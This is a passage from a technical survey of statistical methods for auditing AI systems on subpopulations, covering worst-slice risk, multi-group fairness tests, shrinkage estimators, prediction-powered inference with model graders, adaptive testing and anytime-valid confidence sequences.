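Subbaswamy and colleagues cited earlier work by Jeong and Namkoong to support their claim that their estimator was debiased, meaning that small errors in the fitted quantities have almost no effect on the result. Li and colleagues, who include Namkoong, reply that the earlier work does not treat the cut-off as a separate quantity, and that a separate cut-off needs its own correction. They say that Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof is wrong, partly because it applies a theorem about minimization to a formula that involves no minimization, and that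 the estimator does not appear to be debiased.

The objection to the proof may well be right, but the conclusion about the estimator looks too strong. Consider the formula as Li and colleagues write it out, with the correct fitted rates. Its slope with respect to η is

1 − (fraction of inputs with μ(Z) above η) / a

At the correct cut-off that fraction is a, so the slope is zero and a small error in η hardly changes the result. The correction term corrects for small errors in the fitted rates. Both estimators should therefore be nearly unbiased in large samples when the rates are spread smoothly. For an evaluator, it matters much more whether the fitted model finds the right inputs.

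### The smallest acceptable fraction

A single value of a can be hard to justify. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on a group that ought to be protected. In a study of drug doses, they used 5 percent because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

The evaluator can also start from a tolerance t and look for the smallest fraction at which performance is acceptable:

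a* = the smallest a for which W_a ≤ t

Li and colleagues call a* a certificate of robustness. A smaller a* is better because it means that even small subpopulations meet the tolerance. W_a never rises as a grows, so software can find a* by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

With the slice label as Z and a of at least 2 percent, W_a in the running example is 0.01 + 0.0038/a. At a tolerance of 10 percent, a* is 0.0038 / 0.09, or 4.2 percent. It would be 13.8 percent if Z included the outcome and zero if Z were only the day of the week. A reported a* therefore means little unless the developer also names the attributes.

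The estimated a* is also not a statistical certificate unless the evaluator allows for error. Li and colleagues calculate it from the fitted rates without the correction. If the model underestimates the failure rates of the worst inputs, the estimated a* will be smaller than the true value.

An evaluator who cares about several sizes can average W_a over them. Giving equal weight to a = 5 percent and to the whole population would score the assistant at 5.0 percent. This score partly reflects the total number of failures, but it is harder to explain.

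### Drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues tried the measure on data from 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can vary tenfold between people. They compared four models that predicted the square root of the dose, and used all the patient information available to the models as Z. Linear regression, the simplest model, did about as well as the other three at every subpopulation size, which is a good reason to prefer it. But at a = 5 percent, the models' squared errors on the worst subpopulation were up to six times the average.

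Provided the fitted losses were accurate, the sixfold increase should reflect real differences between kinds of patient, because Z did not include the correct dose. If Z had included it, a model whose errors followed the same bell curve for every patient would have shown a ratio of about 5.6 by chance alone.

Their second study tested four models that sorted satellite images from around the world into 62 kinds of land use. The models had accuracies of 59 to 61 percent on images from 2002 to 2013. Three were first trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and one of these had the lowest average loss. The fourth was based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its estimated loss on the worst subpopulations was much lower than the others'.

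Images from 2016 to 2018 supported the choice of CLIP. It classified 56 percent of them correctly, compared with 51 to 53 percent for the other three. For images from Africa, the figures were 38 percent and 31 to 33 percent. Further comparisons paired CLIP models with older networks of similar accuracy:

| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Estimated loss, worst 10% | Accuracy, later images |
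|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 40% |
| CLIP, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 45% |

The evidence for the measure is weaker than these results suggest. Every comparison sets a CLIP model against models trained on ImageNet, so they amount to one success repeated several times. In the main comparison, Li and colleagues also adjusted CLIP's confidence, raising its average loss from 1.6 to match the worst of the other models, so that average loss would not reveal which model was best. But an evaluator using the unadjusted losses would have picked CLIP immediately. If the adjustment made CLIP less confident, it would also have reduced CLIP's largest losses, which come from confident mistakes. The accuracy figures are unaffected, because changing a model's confidence in this way does not change its answers.

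Li and colleagues found that the fitted losses could be well below the most extreme actual losses, particularly for one of the ImageNet models. They also used graded losses throughout and left a thorough study of 0-or-1 losses to future work. An evaluator who counts failures therefore has the theory but little evidence of how well the method works in practice.

### A test for many crossed groups

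The same average over a tail can help an auditor who has a definite list of groups but far too many to test one by one. Crossing k yes-or-no attributes, for example, gives 2^k groups. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023) first ask how many samples it takes to test the largest gap between any group's rate and the average rate.

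Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a system that treats all G groups alike from one where some group's rate differs from the average by at least ε (epsilon). If the groups are equally common and the auditor samples people at random, any reliable test needs a number of samples of the order of

G / ε²

Detecting a gap of ε in one group takes about 1/ε² samples from that group. With G equally sized groups, only one sample in G comes from any particular group, so the test needs about G/ε² samples in total. Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles G and therefore doubles the required sample. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups, and 20 give more than a million.

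Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore relax the question. They take the groups with the largest gaps, up to a total weight of a, and test whether their weighted average gap is zero or at least ε. The weights can be the groups' shares of the population or others the auditor chooses. A few small groups may have large gaps as long as this average stays below ε.

Their test never estimates the rate of each group. It estimates how much the rates vary between groups, using the fact that

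weighted variance of the group rates ≥ a × (average gap over the worst fraction)²

and it reports a violation if the estimated variance is at least aε²/2. To estimate the variance, the auditor needs pairs of people from the same group. If the groups differ, two people from one group will have the same outcome more often than two people chosen at random. Such pairs turn up surprisingly early, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. With G equally common groups, the first pair appears after roughly √G samples.

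The required sample is at most of the order of

√G / (a ε²) + G^(1/3) / (a² ε⁴)

For fixed a and ε, the first term eventually dominates, so the required sample size doubles with every two added attributes instead of every one. If the groups have unequal weights, the auditor can often use fewer samples by drawing from each group in proportion to its weight to the power 2/3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that no test based on random samples can improve on √G when the groups are equally common.

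According to these formulas, the relaxed test saves samples only for very long lists of groups. With a = 10 percent and ε = 10 percentage points, and ignoring constants, its guarantee is better than G/ε² only when there are more than about a million groups, at which point both formulas give around 100 million samples. The relaxed test has no advantage for the 20 slices in the running example.

An auditor who can choose whom to sample can do better by picking groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be picked, and taking two people from each. The required number of samples is then on the order of 1/(a²ε⁴), regardless of the number of groups, provided that no group is too large. In simulations with 1,024 equally common groups, this method was almost perfect with 100 samples. But the simulated gap between groups was large, with a rate of 5 percent in a random fifth of the groups and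 50 percent in the rest.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculate how many attributes an audit with 50,000 random samples could handle, for a gap of 10 points and an error rate of 45 percent, which is barely better than guessing. They give about 17 yes-or-no attributes for the largest gap and 25 for the relaxed measure with a = 10 percent, although their printed formula for the relaxed measure gives 29. The figure of 25 comes from a lower bound on the error, so it shows that a test must fail with more attributes but doesn't show that any test works with fewer. They nevertheless present it as the number of attributes an auditor can test reliably.

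The relaxed test can miss the kind of group that an average hides. In the running example, the bad slice has a failure rate 18.6 points above the average. With a = 10 percent, the average gap over the worst fraction is about 4 points, so a test designed to detect 10 points may well pass the system. A group with 0.1 percent of the population could fail every time and add at most 1 point to that gap. A group with fewer than two people in the sample also adds nothing to the part of the estimate that uses pairs.

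Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the test may miss rare groups that the auditor never samples. They expect this to be uncommon in practice and call for studies on real data. They recommend the smallest value of a that the budget allows. An auditor who already suspects a group should test it directly, since 40 tests of that group reveal more about it than 2,000 spread over 1,024 groups.

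## Borrowing data between slices

An exact bound for one slice uses only that slice's tests, which wastes data if slices resemble one another. An assistant that fails about 1 percent of the time in each of 19 slices will probably do about as well in the twentieth, so an evaluator with few tests there could estimate its failure rate partly from the other 19. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) argues for this approach on public leaderboards, where models' scores in different domains are strongly correlated.

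*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when to end an evaluation, recommends partial pooling, which gives steadier estimates when some groups have far fewer items than others. Partial pooling is a compromise between reporting each slice's observed rate, which is right on average but imprecise, and reporting the pooled rate for every slice, which is precise but wrong wherever a slice differs from the rest.

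### Shrinkage

The usual compromise is a weighted mean of the slice's observed rate and a predicted rate:

estimate = B × observed rate + (1 − B) × predicted rate

B = v / (v + s²/n)

Here n is the number of tests in the slice, s² is the variance of a single score, and v is the variance of the true slice rates around their predictions. The sampling variance of the observed rate is therefore s²/n. The simplest prediction is the pooled rate. With many tests, B is close to 1 and the estimate follows the slice's own results. With few tests, or when slices differ little, the estimate moves towards the prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage.

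Suppose the bad slice in the running example shows 8 failures in 40 tests, and the evaluator uses the true pooled rate of 1.38 percent as the prediction. Experience with earlier versions suggests that slice rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so v is 0.0004. If the evaluator calculates the sampling variance from the slice's own observed rate, then

s²/n = 0.20 × 0.80 / 40 = 0.0040

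B = 0.0004 / 0.0044 = 0.09

and the estimate is 3.1 percent. If the evaluator uses the variance of scores in the whole pool, then

s²/n = 0.0138 × 0.9862 / 40 = 0.00034

B = 0.0004 / 0.00074 = 0.54

and the estimate is 11.4 percent. The true rate is 20 percent.

The two answers differ because the variance of a 0-or-1 score depends on the failure rate. The variance is about 12 times as high at a 20 percent failure rate as at 1.38 percent, so the first calculation gives the slice's results too little weight because the assistant failed so often. It also gives too much weight to the results of a slice with no failures. The estimated variance there is zero, so the estimate stays at 0 percent however few tests the slice had. With the pooled variance, a slice with no failures in 40 tests gets an estimate of 0.6 percent.

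The pooled variance is the better choice here. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a beta-binomial model, which treats the results as counts and keeps every rate between 0 and 100 percent. With the same mean and standard deviation as above, such a model estimates the bad slice's rate at 11.6 percent.

Both versions depend heavily on how much the evaluator thinks slices vary:

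| Standard deviation between slices | Estimate with the slice's own variance | Estimate with the pooled variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 2 points | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| 4 points | 6.7% | 16.7% |

If the assumed spread between slices is too small, more tests correct the error only slowly. A slice that fails 80 of 400 tests has an observed failure rate of 20 percent, but with an assumed standard deviation of 2 points and the slice's own variance, its estimate would still be only 10.7 percent.

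*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools data from related subdomains and uses imprecise probability, which replaces a single starting assumption with a range of them. Doing the same here would at least show an evaluator how much the result depends on the assumed spread between slices.

### Better predictions

A prediction made for a specific slice can give a much better estimate than the pooled rate. If the predicted rate from slices in similar languages were 15 percent, even the first calculation would give 15.5 percent instead of 3.1 percent.

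Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, predict each slice's accuracy with a regression. It uses the text of the questions, the language model's confidence, and which model and task the results come from. They then shrink the observed rate towards the prediction, using the slice's own variance. This is an empirical Bayes method, which means that it estimates v from the data. For each slice they calculate

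(observed rate − predicted rate)² − sampling variance

and average the results, replacing a negative average with zero. In the running example, with the pooled rate as the prediction, this gives a standard deviation of about 4 points and an estimate of about 6.7 percent for the bad slice.

They tested four small language models on multiple-choice questions, repeatedly drawing small samples and comparing the estimates with results on the full data. The average squared error was 30 percent lower than with observed rates and 20 percent lower than with the regression alone. But on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, the squared error was 60 percent higher than with observed rates.

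The regression's predictions varied between language models but barely between tasks for the same model. So when an evaluator tests only one system, the method pulls each slice's estimate towards roughly that system's average, as in the running example.

SureMap, a method from Khodak and colleagues, makes more use of how the slices are built. It treats a slice's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute and a remainder for the combination of attributes. Results for women of all ages and for older people of both sexes therefore help estimate the rate for older women. SureMap uses a pooled variance and chooses the sizes of these effects by minimizing an estimate of its own squared error.

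SureMap was clearly more accurate than the alternatives, especially for small subgroups, in tests on hospital records and on a language model's income predictions. On speech recognition, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method.

SureMap can also borrow data from other customers who use the same system. Khodak and colleagues tested this on census data, treating 50 states and territories as customers. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's estimates typically had half the error of the observed rates, although they were worse than the observed rates in two of the 50. Data from even one other customer helped.

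*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) models how a medical classifier's scores depend on the patient's true condition, demographic group and other characteristics. It uses this evaluation model to calculate measures such as the false positive rate for each group.

They tested the method on a simulated population of five million people with six patterns of classifier scores, using samples of up to 10,000. In every pattern, at least one of their evaluation models beat estimates from each group's own data. But when attributes interacted, the simplest model had much larger errors than those estimates, even for some of the larger groups. That model adds up the separate effects of age, race and sex, so it misses failures that occur only for a particular combination of them.

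Miller and colleagues guard against this by checking how well the evaluation model predicts scores left out of the fitting. If a simple description of the group's own scores does better, they advise changing the model or going back to the group's own data. This check has little power in a group with only a few dozen tests, where the evaluator most needs it.

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, instead create artificial test data. Their method, 3S, trains a generative model on the real test set, generates many more records for a small subgroup, and runs the classifier on those. For subgroups defined by two attributes, the average error in estimated performance was 11.9, compared with 20.3 for real test data alone.

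The improvement comes from patterns that the generator learns across the whole test set. The generator adds no new observations, so artificial records do not count as tests. If a system made no errors on 10,000 of them, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 0.03 percent, but the evidence would still be the original 40 tests and the generator's assumptions. In 3S the generator also supplies the correct answers. By contrast, writing new prompts for a slice, running the assistant on them and having people score the replies does produce new evidence.

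### Cheap graders and a few human labels

An evaluator can also borrow from a large number of cheap scores within the same slice. A language model can grade thousands of answers, but its errors may bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure that bias and remove it:

estimate = average grader score − average of (grader score − human score)

The first average covers many prompts that have only grader scores, and the second covers the few that people have also checked. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this approach as treating grader bias as a given and correcting for it, instead of trying to build a better grader.

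Suppose a grader scores 1,000 prompts from the bad slice and marks 14 percent as failures. On another 40 prompts, people find 8 failures and the grader finds 6 of them, with no false alarms. The grader missed failures on 2 of the 40 prompts, or 5 percent, so the corrected estimate is 14 + 5 = 19 percent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any number of prompts and gives its variance. With M prompts that only the grader scored and m that people also checked, the variance is

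q(1 − q)/M + (D − (R_s − q)²)/m

where q is the rate at which the grader reports failures and D is the fraction of prompts on which it disagrees with people. The table applies this formula with M = 1,000 and m = 40, and shows standard errors in percentage points.

| | Human labels alone | Grader misses 30% of failures | Grader also fails 5% of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice with a 20% failure rate | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
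| Slice with a 1% failure rate | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

When failures are rare, even a few false alarms from the grader can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids most of this loss by giving the grader less weight when it is uninformative.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine the tuned version with shrinkage. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type. Instead of a grader, they used earlier models' results on the same questions. One version used the answers of a single mathematics model, which predicted phi-4's results poorly. Another used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, a much better predictor. Repeating the sampling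 100 times gave these typical errors (root mean squared errors, in percentage points):

| Method | Mathematics model's answers | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each task type's own results | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned version with shrinkage | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Shrinkage that also groups related task types | 7.2 | 5.9 |

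Shrinking estimates towards the overall average, with no other information, hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from using information about each task type or question.

Their second study used 68,371 human ratings of language models' replies, divided into 63 slices by model and type of conversation. The predictions came from a language-model judge and from features of the conversations, such as the length of the reply. In the quarter of slices with the least precise observed averages, the 95 percent intervals were 15 points wide on a 100-point scale without borrowing, 12 with the tuned correction, and 7 when shrinkage was added to the correction.

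These methods need human labels on a random sample of replies. When Kawano and colleagues instead drew samples in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, the estimates were biased, and adding labels did not reduce the bias. The intervals contained the true averages far less than 95 percent of the time. An evaluator who has people check mainly the replies that users complained about would face the same problem.

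### Does the worst slice benefit?

The case for borrowing starts from a 1961 result by James and Stein. If an evaluator measures three or more quantities with equally large, normally distributed errors, a suitable amount of shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The experiments above are generally consistent with this result. Shrinkage also counters the winner's curse. If all 20 slices truly fail 2 percent of the time, it pulls estimates that are too high by chance back towards 2 percent.

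But the result concerns the total error over all the quantities, so the estimate for one of them can get worse. An evaluator looking for the worst slice cares mainly about the slice that differs most from the rest. In the running example, with the pooled variance and a standard deviation of 2 points, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by about 43 percent in each of the 19 good slices. In the bad slice, the typical error rises from 6.3 to 9.2 percentage points, almost always because the estimate is too low.

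A better estimate of the spread greatly reduces this error. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the bad slice's typical error is slightly lower than without borrowing, although its estimate is still more than 3 points too low on average. But the estimated spread depends largely on that one bad slice. If the slice has too few failures by chance, its measured failure rate is too low, and so is the estimated spread, which pulls the slice's estimate even closer to the overall average. Suppose the assistant fails only 4 of the 40 tests. The formula that Fogliato and colleagues use would then give a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the estimate for the bad slice would be 2.3 percent. The exact upper bound from the same 40 tests is about 21 percent.

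When researchers score these methods by average error, a low score can hide a very bad estimate for a rare slice, just as the pooled failure rate hides the failures in that slice. SureMap's tuning weights each slice's squared error by its number of tests, and Kawano and colleagues weight errors by traffic in their study of ratings. With either weighting, the bad slice would count for 2 percent of the total.

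Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. They advise looking at confidence intervals as well. Fogliato and colleagues say that someone interested in only some of the slices should not aim to minimize the average error over all of them. This applies to an evaluator who wants to know the worst slice's failure rate.

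### Average coverage and coverage for each slice

Confidence intervals solve the problem only if they are reliable for the worst slice. The exact bound is at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time in every slice. The intervals that Fogliato and colleagues use have a weaker property called average coverage, which means that at least 95 percent of the intervals across all slices contain the true rate.

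With 20 slices, a method could achieve 95 percent average coverage if its upper limits always held for the 19 good slices and never held for the bad one. The beta-binomial model comes close to this. With a mean of 1.38 percent, a standard deviation of 2 points and 8 failures in 40 tests, its 95 percent upper limit for the bad slice is about 18 percent, below the true rate. If the evaluator repeated the 40 tests many times, the limit would be too low about 73 percent of the time, yet average coverage over the 20 slices could still be about 96 percent.

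| Method | When its intervals or bounds are reliable |
|---|---|
| Exact bound from the slice's own tests | In every slice, for any number of independent tests |
| Prediction-powered inference within one slice | In every slice, but only with enough human labels |
| Empirical Bayes intervals in Fogliato and colleagues | On average over slices |
| SureMap, model-based metrics and hierarchical models | If the model of how slices vary is right |
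| Artificial test data (3S) | No proof, only experimental checks |

The experiments mostly report averages too. Kawano and colleagues found coverage of 93 to 95 percent averaged over the 34 task types, so coverage could still be much lower in one of them. They note that their model's assumptions matter most in the smallest slices, which borrow the most from other slices. Miller and colleagues found their intervals slightly overconfident. 3S trains several generators and bases its intervals on how much their results differ. These intervals covered the true values more often than the alternatives did, but every generator learns from the same test set, so any peculiarity of that sample affects them all. van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when a subgroup has only a handful of real records.

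*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US agency NIST, applies statistical models of this kind to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These generalized linear mixed models estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each system. NIST says that they give more precise results than simple averages when they are well specified, but need more assumptions.

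Such models can also help evaluators find a hidden slice. The tested systems scored about 83 percent on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. Scores varied more between questions in the table set than in the argument set, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. An evaluator should therefore check whether the table questions that systems keep failing have something in common.

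Prediction-powered inference comes closest to a guarantee for each slice, because the human labels correct for any errors the grader makes. But its usual intervals rely on the normal approximation. If the human labelers find no failures in 40 prompts and the grader agrees on every one, the estimated error of the correction is zero.

An exact alternative is to add an upper bound on the failures the grader reports to an upper bound on those it misses, each with a 2.5 percent chance of error. With no reported failures in 1,000 prompts and no missed failures in the 40 that people checked, the combined bound is 9.2 percent. The 40 human labels alone give a bound of 7.2 percent. The 1,000 clean grader scores do not lower the exact bound because only people can find the failures the grader misses.

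An evaluator can tighten the upper bound on the bad slice's failure rate by assuming it is close to that of a similar slice. If the similar slice passes all 1,000 of its tests and the bad slice's failure rate is at most 2 percentage points higher, then the bad slice fails at most 2.3 percent of the time. Certifying that figure directly would take 129 tests of the bad slice without a failure. But if the evaluator has no other reason to believe the assumption, checking it would take about as many tests of the bad slice as certifying the figure directly.

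## Steering tests towards likely failures

An evaluator can use early results to decide where to run further tests. Suppose the evaluator in the running example runs 50 tests on each of the 20 slices, which uses half the budget, and divides the other 1,000 among the slices with 3 or more failures. The bad slice reaches 3 failures 99.9 percent of the time and each good slice 1.4 percent of the time, so the bad slice usually gets at least 500 further tests. On those new tests alone, the standard error of its failure rate is at most 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 points in a random sample of 2,000 prompts.

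### Searching for the worst slice

Statisticians call this kind of search best-arm identification, after a gambler who tries several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") to find the one that pays most. Here each slice is a machine and each failure is a payout. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) describes the two usual versions. The tester either maximizes the chance of picking the slice with the highest failure rate within a fixed budget of tests, or uses as few tests as possible to pick it with a fixed confidence, meaning with probability 1 − δ.

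Elimination algorithms are a common solution:

1. Test every remaining slice the same number of times.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each slice's failure rate.
3. Drop any slice whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
4. Repeat until one slice is left or the tests run out.

Suppose slices A, B and C truly fail 20, 5 and 1 percent of the time, and the evaluator plans up to four rounds of 50 tests per slice. That makes 24 bounds (three slices, four rounds, lower and upper), so a Bonferroni correction allows each an error probability of 0.05/24. If the observed failures stay close to the expected numbers, the exact bounds are:

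| Tests per slice | Lower bound for A | Upper bound for B | Upper bound for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 22.1% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 14.6% | 8.1% (dropped) |
| 150 | 11.6% | 12.8% | |
| 200 | 12.6% | 11.1% (dropped) | |

The search takes 500 tests instead of 600. The evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that A is the worst slice and that it fails between 12.6 and 29.2 percent of the time.

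The number of tests depends on the gaps between the worst slice and the others. To tell apart two slices whose failure rates differ by Δ, an evaluator needs a number of tests of the order of ln(1/δ)/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the tests. For a whole list, the total is roughly proportional to

H = the sum of 1/(R_max − R_s)² over all slices except the worst

In the running example, all 19 gaps are 19 percentage points and H is about 526. If the bad slice failed only 5 percent of the time, the gaps would be 4 points and H would be 11,875, about 23 times as high. (The true increase would be smaller, because scores vary less when failures are rarer.)

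Separating a slice that fails 20 percent of the time from one that fails 19 percent would take thousands of tests, and few evaluators would care which is worse. Harding and Kandasamy therefore penalize each test as well as a wrong choice. The penalty for a wrong choice can be the difference between the two slices' failure rates, so it is small when the rates are close. Their algorithm eliminates slices as above, but also limits how often it tests each one. When it reaches the limit, it picks the remaining slice with the highest observed failure rate. They prove that guessing is the best policy when the gap is small enough compared with the penalty for a test.

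### Adaptive sampling in practice

Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, use the same idea to collect training data for a classifier that does as well as possible on its worst group. To choose which group to sample next, their algorithm adds a margin to each group's observed loss and picks the group with the highest total. The margin shrinks as a group gets more examples, so the algorithm favours groups with high loss or few examples. It also takes a minimum number of examples from every group.

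*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proposes taking each training example from the group that is worst off under the current model. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, a rule that followed the observed losses alone often settled on the wrong mix of groups. The same could happen in testing. If a bad slice passed its first few checks, it would get no more tests, and its observed failure rate would stay too low.

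On a collection of face photographs, accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who made up 14 percent of the data, and adaptive sampling clearly beat both equal and random sampling. On income data, accuracy was lowest for white men, who made up 63 percent of the records, and random sampling did about as well as the adaptive methods. Shekhar and colleagues were retraining a model throughout, so their results do not apply directly to testing a fixed one. But an evaluator can still expect adaptive sampling to help more when the worst slice is rare, because random sampling already gives a common slice plenty of tests.

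*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) steers tests towards likely failures, using a collection of 824 trials and weighting failures by their impact. With 50 trials, its best strategy found 86.1 percent of what a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while equal allocation found 24.9 percent. With 700 trials, the adaptive strategies found more than 99 percent and equal allocation found 81 to 82 percent. This score measures the failures found, so a strategy can score very well while leaving some kinds of input almost untested.

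### Stopping at a convenient moment

Evaluators who watch the results come in will be tempted to stop when the results look good, and an ordinary upper bound does not account for this. Suppose the highest tolerable failure rate is 10 percent, and the evaluator checks the ordinary 95 percent bound after every test and stops once it is no higher than that. The evaluator can certify the slice after 29 tests with no failures, 46 with one, 61 with two, 76 with three or 89 with four. If the true failure rate is exactly 10 percent, the chance of meeting each condition on its own is just under 5 percent, but the chance of meeting at least one within 100 tests is about 11 percent.

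With no limit on the number of tests, a tester would eventually issue a false certificate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

The betting game described earlier solves this problem because it limits the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ. To certify that a slice's failure rate is below 10 percent, the evaluator can multiply the wealth by 0.98/0.90 for every pass and by 0.02/0.10 for every failure, and stop when it reaches 20. Each ratio is the probability of that result at a 2 percent failure rate divided by its probability at a 10 percent failure rate. In the earlier game, these ratios correspond to a stake of 0.89. Zhou and colleagues' simplest method uses the same ratios.

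| Failures | Tests needed, sample size fixed beforehand | Tests needed, checking after every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
| 2 | 61 | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 95 |
| 4 | 89 | 115 |

Repeating the calculation for every possible failure rate gives a confidence sequence, a series of upper bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold at once with probability 1 − δ. These bounds are slightly higher than those that hold only for a single sample size fixed in advance. With the same stake, the bound after 40 tests is 8.7 percent instead of 7.2 if there are no failures, and 17.9 percent instead of 14.9 if there are two.

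Cruder confidence sequences have wider margins. For example, the evaluator could apply the union bound across all sample sizes, giving each sample size n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which add up to δ. Shekhar and colleagues build their margins this way, which adds a term in ln n. With Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the margin at 100 tests from 12.2 to 25.2 percentage points.

A confidence sequence allows early stopping, but other choices based on earlier results can still break a guarantee. Cheng and colleagues repeat some tasks to measure how much answers vary. They note that their intervals would need a separate proof if the evaluator chose which tasks to repeat after seeing results.

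### Finding a bad slice and ruling one out

An evaluator can stop after finding one bad slice, but certifying the system requires showing that every slice on the list meets the tolerance. The elimination example does not show this, because slice C was dropped when the upper bound on its failure rate was 8.1 percent. That was low enough to show that C was not the worst slice, but too high to show that it met a tolerance of 5 percent.

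Zhou and colleagues treat these as separate hypotheses. The first is that every group with at least a given share of the inputs meets the standard. The auditor can reject it at any time once their bets against suspicious groups have won enough, however they chose the tests. The second is that this auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set budget and keep finding failing groups afterwards. Rejecting this second hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can usefully reject it before the budget is spent, because a persistent auditor might still find a failing group.

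Passing the audit rules out a failing group only in the limit of a very large budget, and only if the strategy is sure to find such a group eventually. The experiments used simulated results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a weakness planted in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who spread their tests evenly, or used a search model trained beforehand, often passed the faulty system.

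Their adaptive auditor instead retrains a model after each answer to predict where the system will fail. Their best method divides the gambler's money over many possible starting times, since the auditor may take a while to find the failing group. They also tried it on software that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The software's answers matched people's 88 percent of the time overall, but the rate in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The auditor was not given the categories, yet it tested the weakest ones most.

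Checking after every test can also reduce the number of tests needed for certification. In an earlier example, an assistant that failed 2 percent of the time in all 20 slices had a 35 percent chance of meeting a tolerance of 10 percent with 100 tests per slice. If the evaluator uses the betting rule and stops testing each slice once it qualifies, a slice takes about 60 tests on average. All 20 slices then take about 1,200 tests on average, and the same budget of 2,000 tests is enough more than 99 percent of the time. Slices without failures qualify after 36 tests, which leaves more tests for slices with a few failures.

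The argument for the largest bound still applies, so this rule needs no correction for the number of slices. But every slice needs at least 36 tests, even where nobody expects a problem, for a total of at least 720.

### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator can also change how often individual inputs come up, without a list of slices, and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. If P(z) is how often input z occurs in real use and Q(z) is how often the evaluator draws it, the estimated failure rate is the average over the tests of

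loss × P(z)/Q(z)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searching for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail in use. The weights make it possible to recover that probability.

Suppose half of the 2,000 prompts in the running example come from the bad slice. A failure there gets a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and a failure elsewhere gets 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The evaluator expects 200 failures in the bad slice and 10 elsewhere, so the estimate is

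(200 × 0.04 + 10 × 1.96) / 2,000 = 27.6 / 2,000 = 0.0138

This is the right pooled rate, but its standard error is 0.31 percentage points, higher than the 0.26 from ordinary sampling. The error is higher because most of the assistant's failures occur outside the bad slice, where this plan runs fewer tests. If the other slices failed only 0.01 percent of the time, the same plan would match the precision of ordinary sampling with about a twelfth of the tests.

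Kim and colleagues rely on the concentration of failures on a few inputs, described earlier, to make this work. They use the cross-entropy method to learn which inputs to oversample. Every slot in a mathematics template starts with all its values equally likely. The method then has six steps:

1. Draw a sample of problems from the current distribution and score the model's answers.
2. Keep only the failures. If there are none, leave the distribution as it is and draw again.
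3. Work out how common each value is among the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q so that values the method has already oversampled do not look worse than they are.
4. Move each slot's distribution a tenth of the way towards those shares.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix in 10, 30 or 50 percent of ordinary samples, and estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

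The fraction 2/7 accounted for most of gpt-oss-20b's failures on one template. After ten rounds, the method would draw it about 55 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Mixing in 10 percent of ordinary samples would lower that to about half the time. The mixing also caps the weight of any single failure, even an unexpected one, at 10, because the method still draws every input at least a tenth as often as ordinary sampling does.

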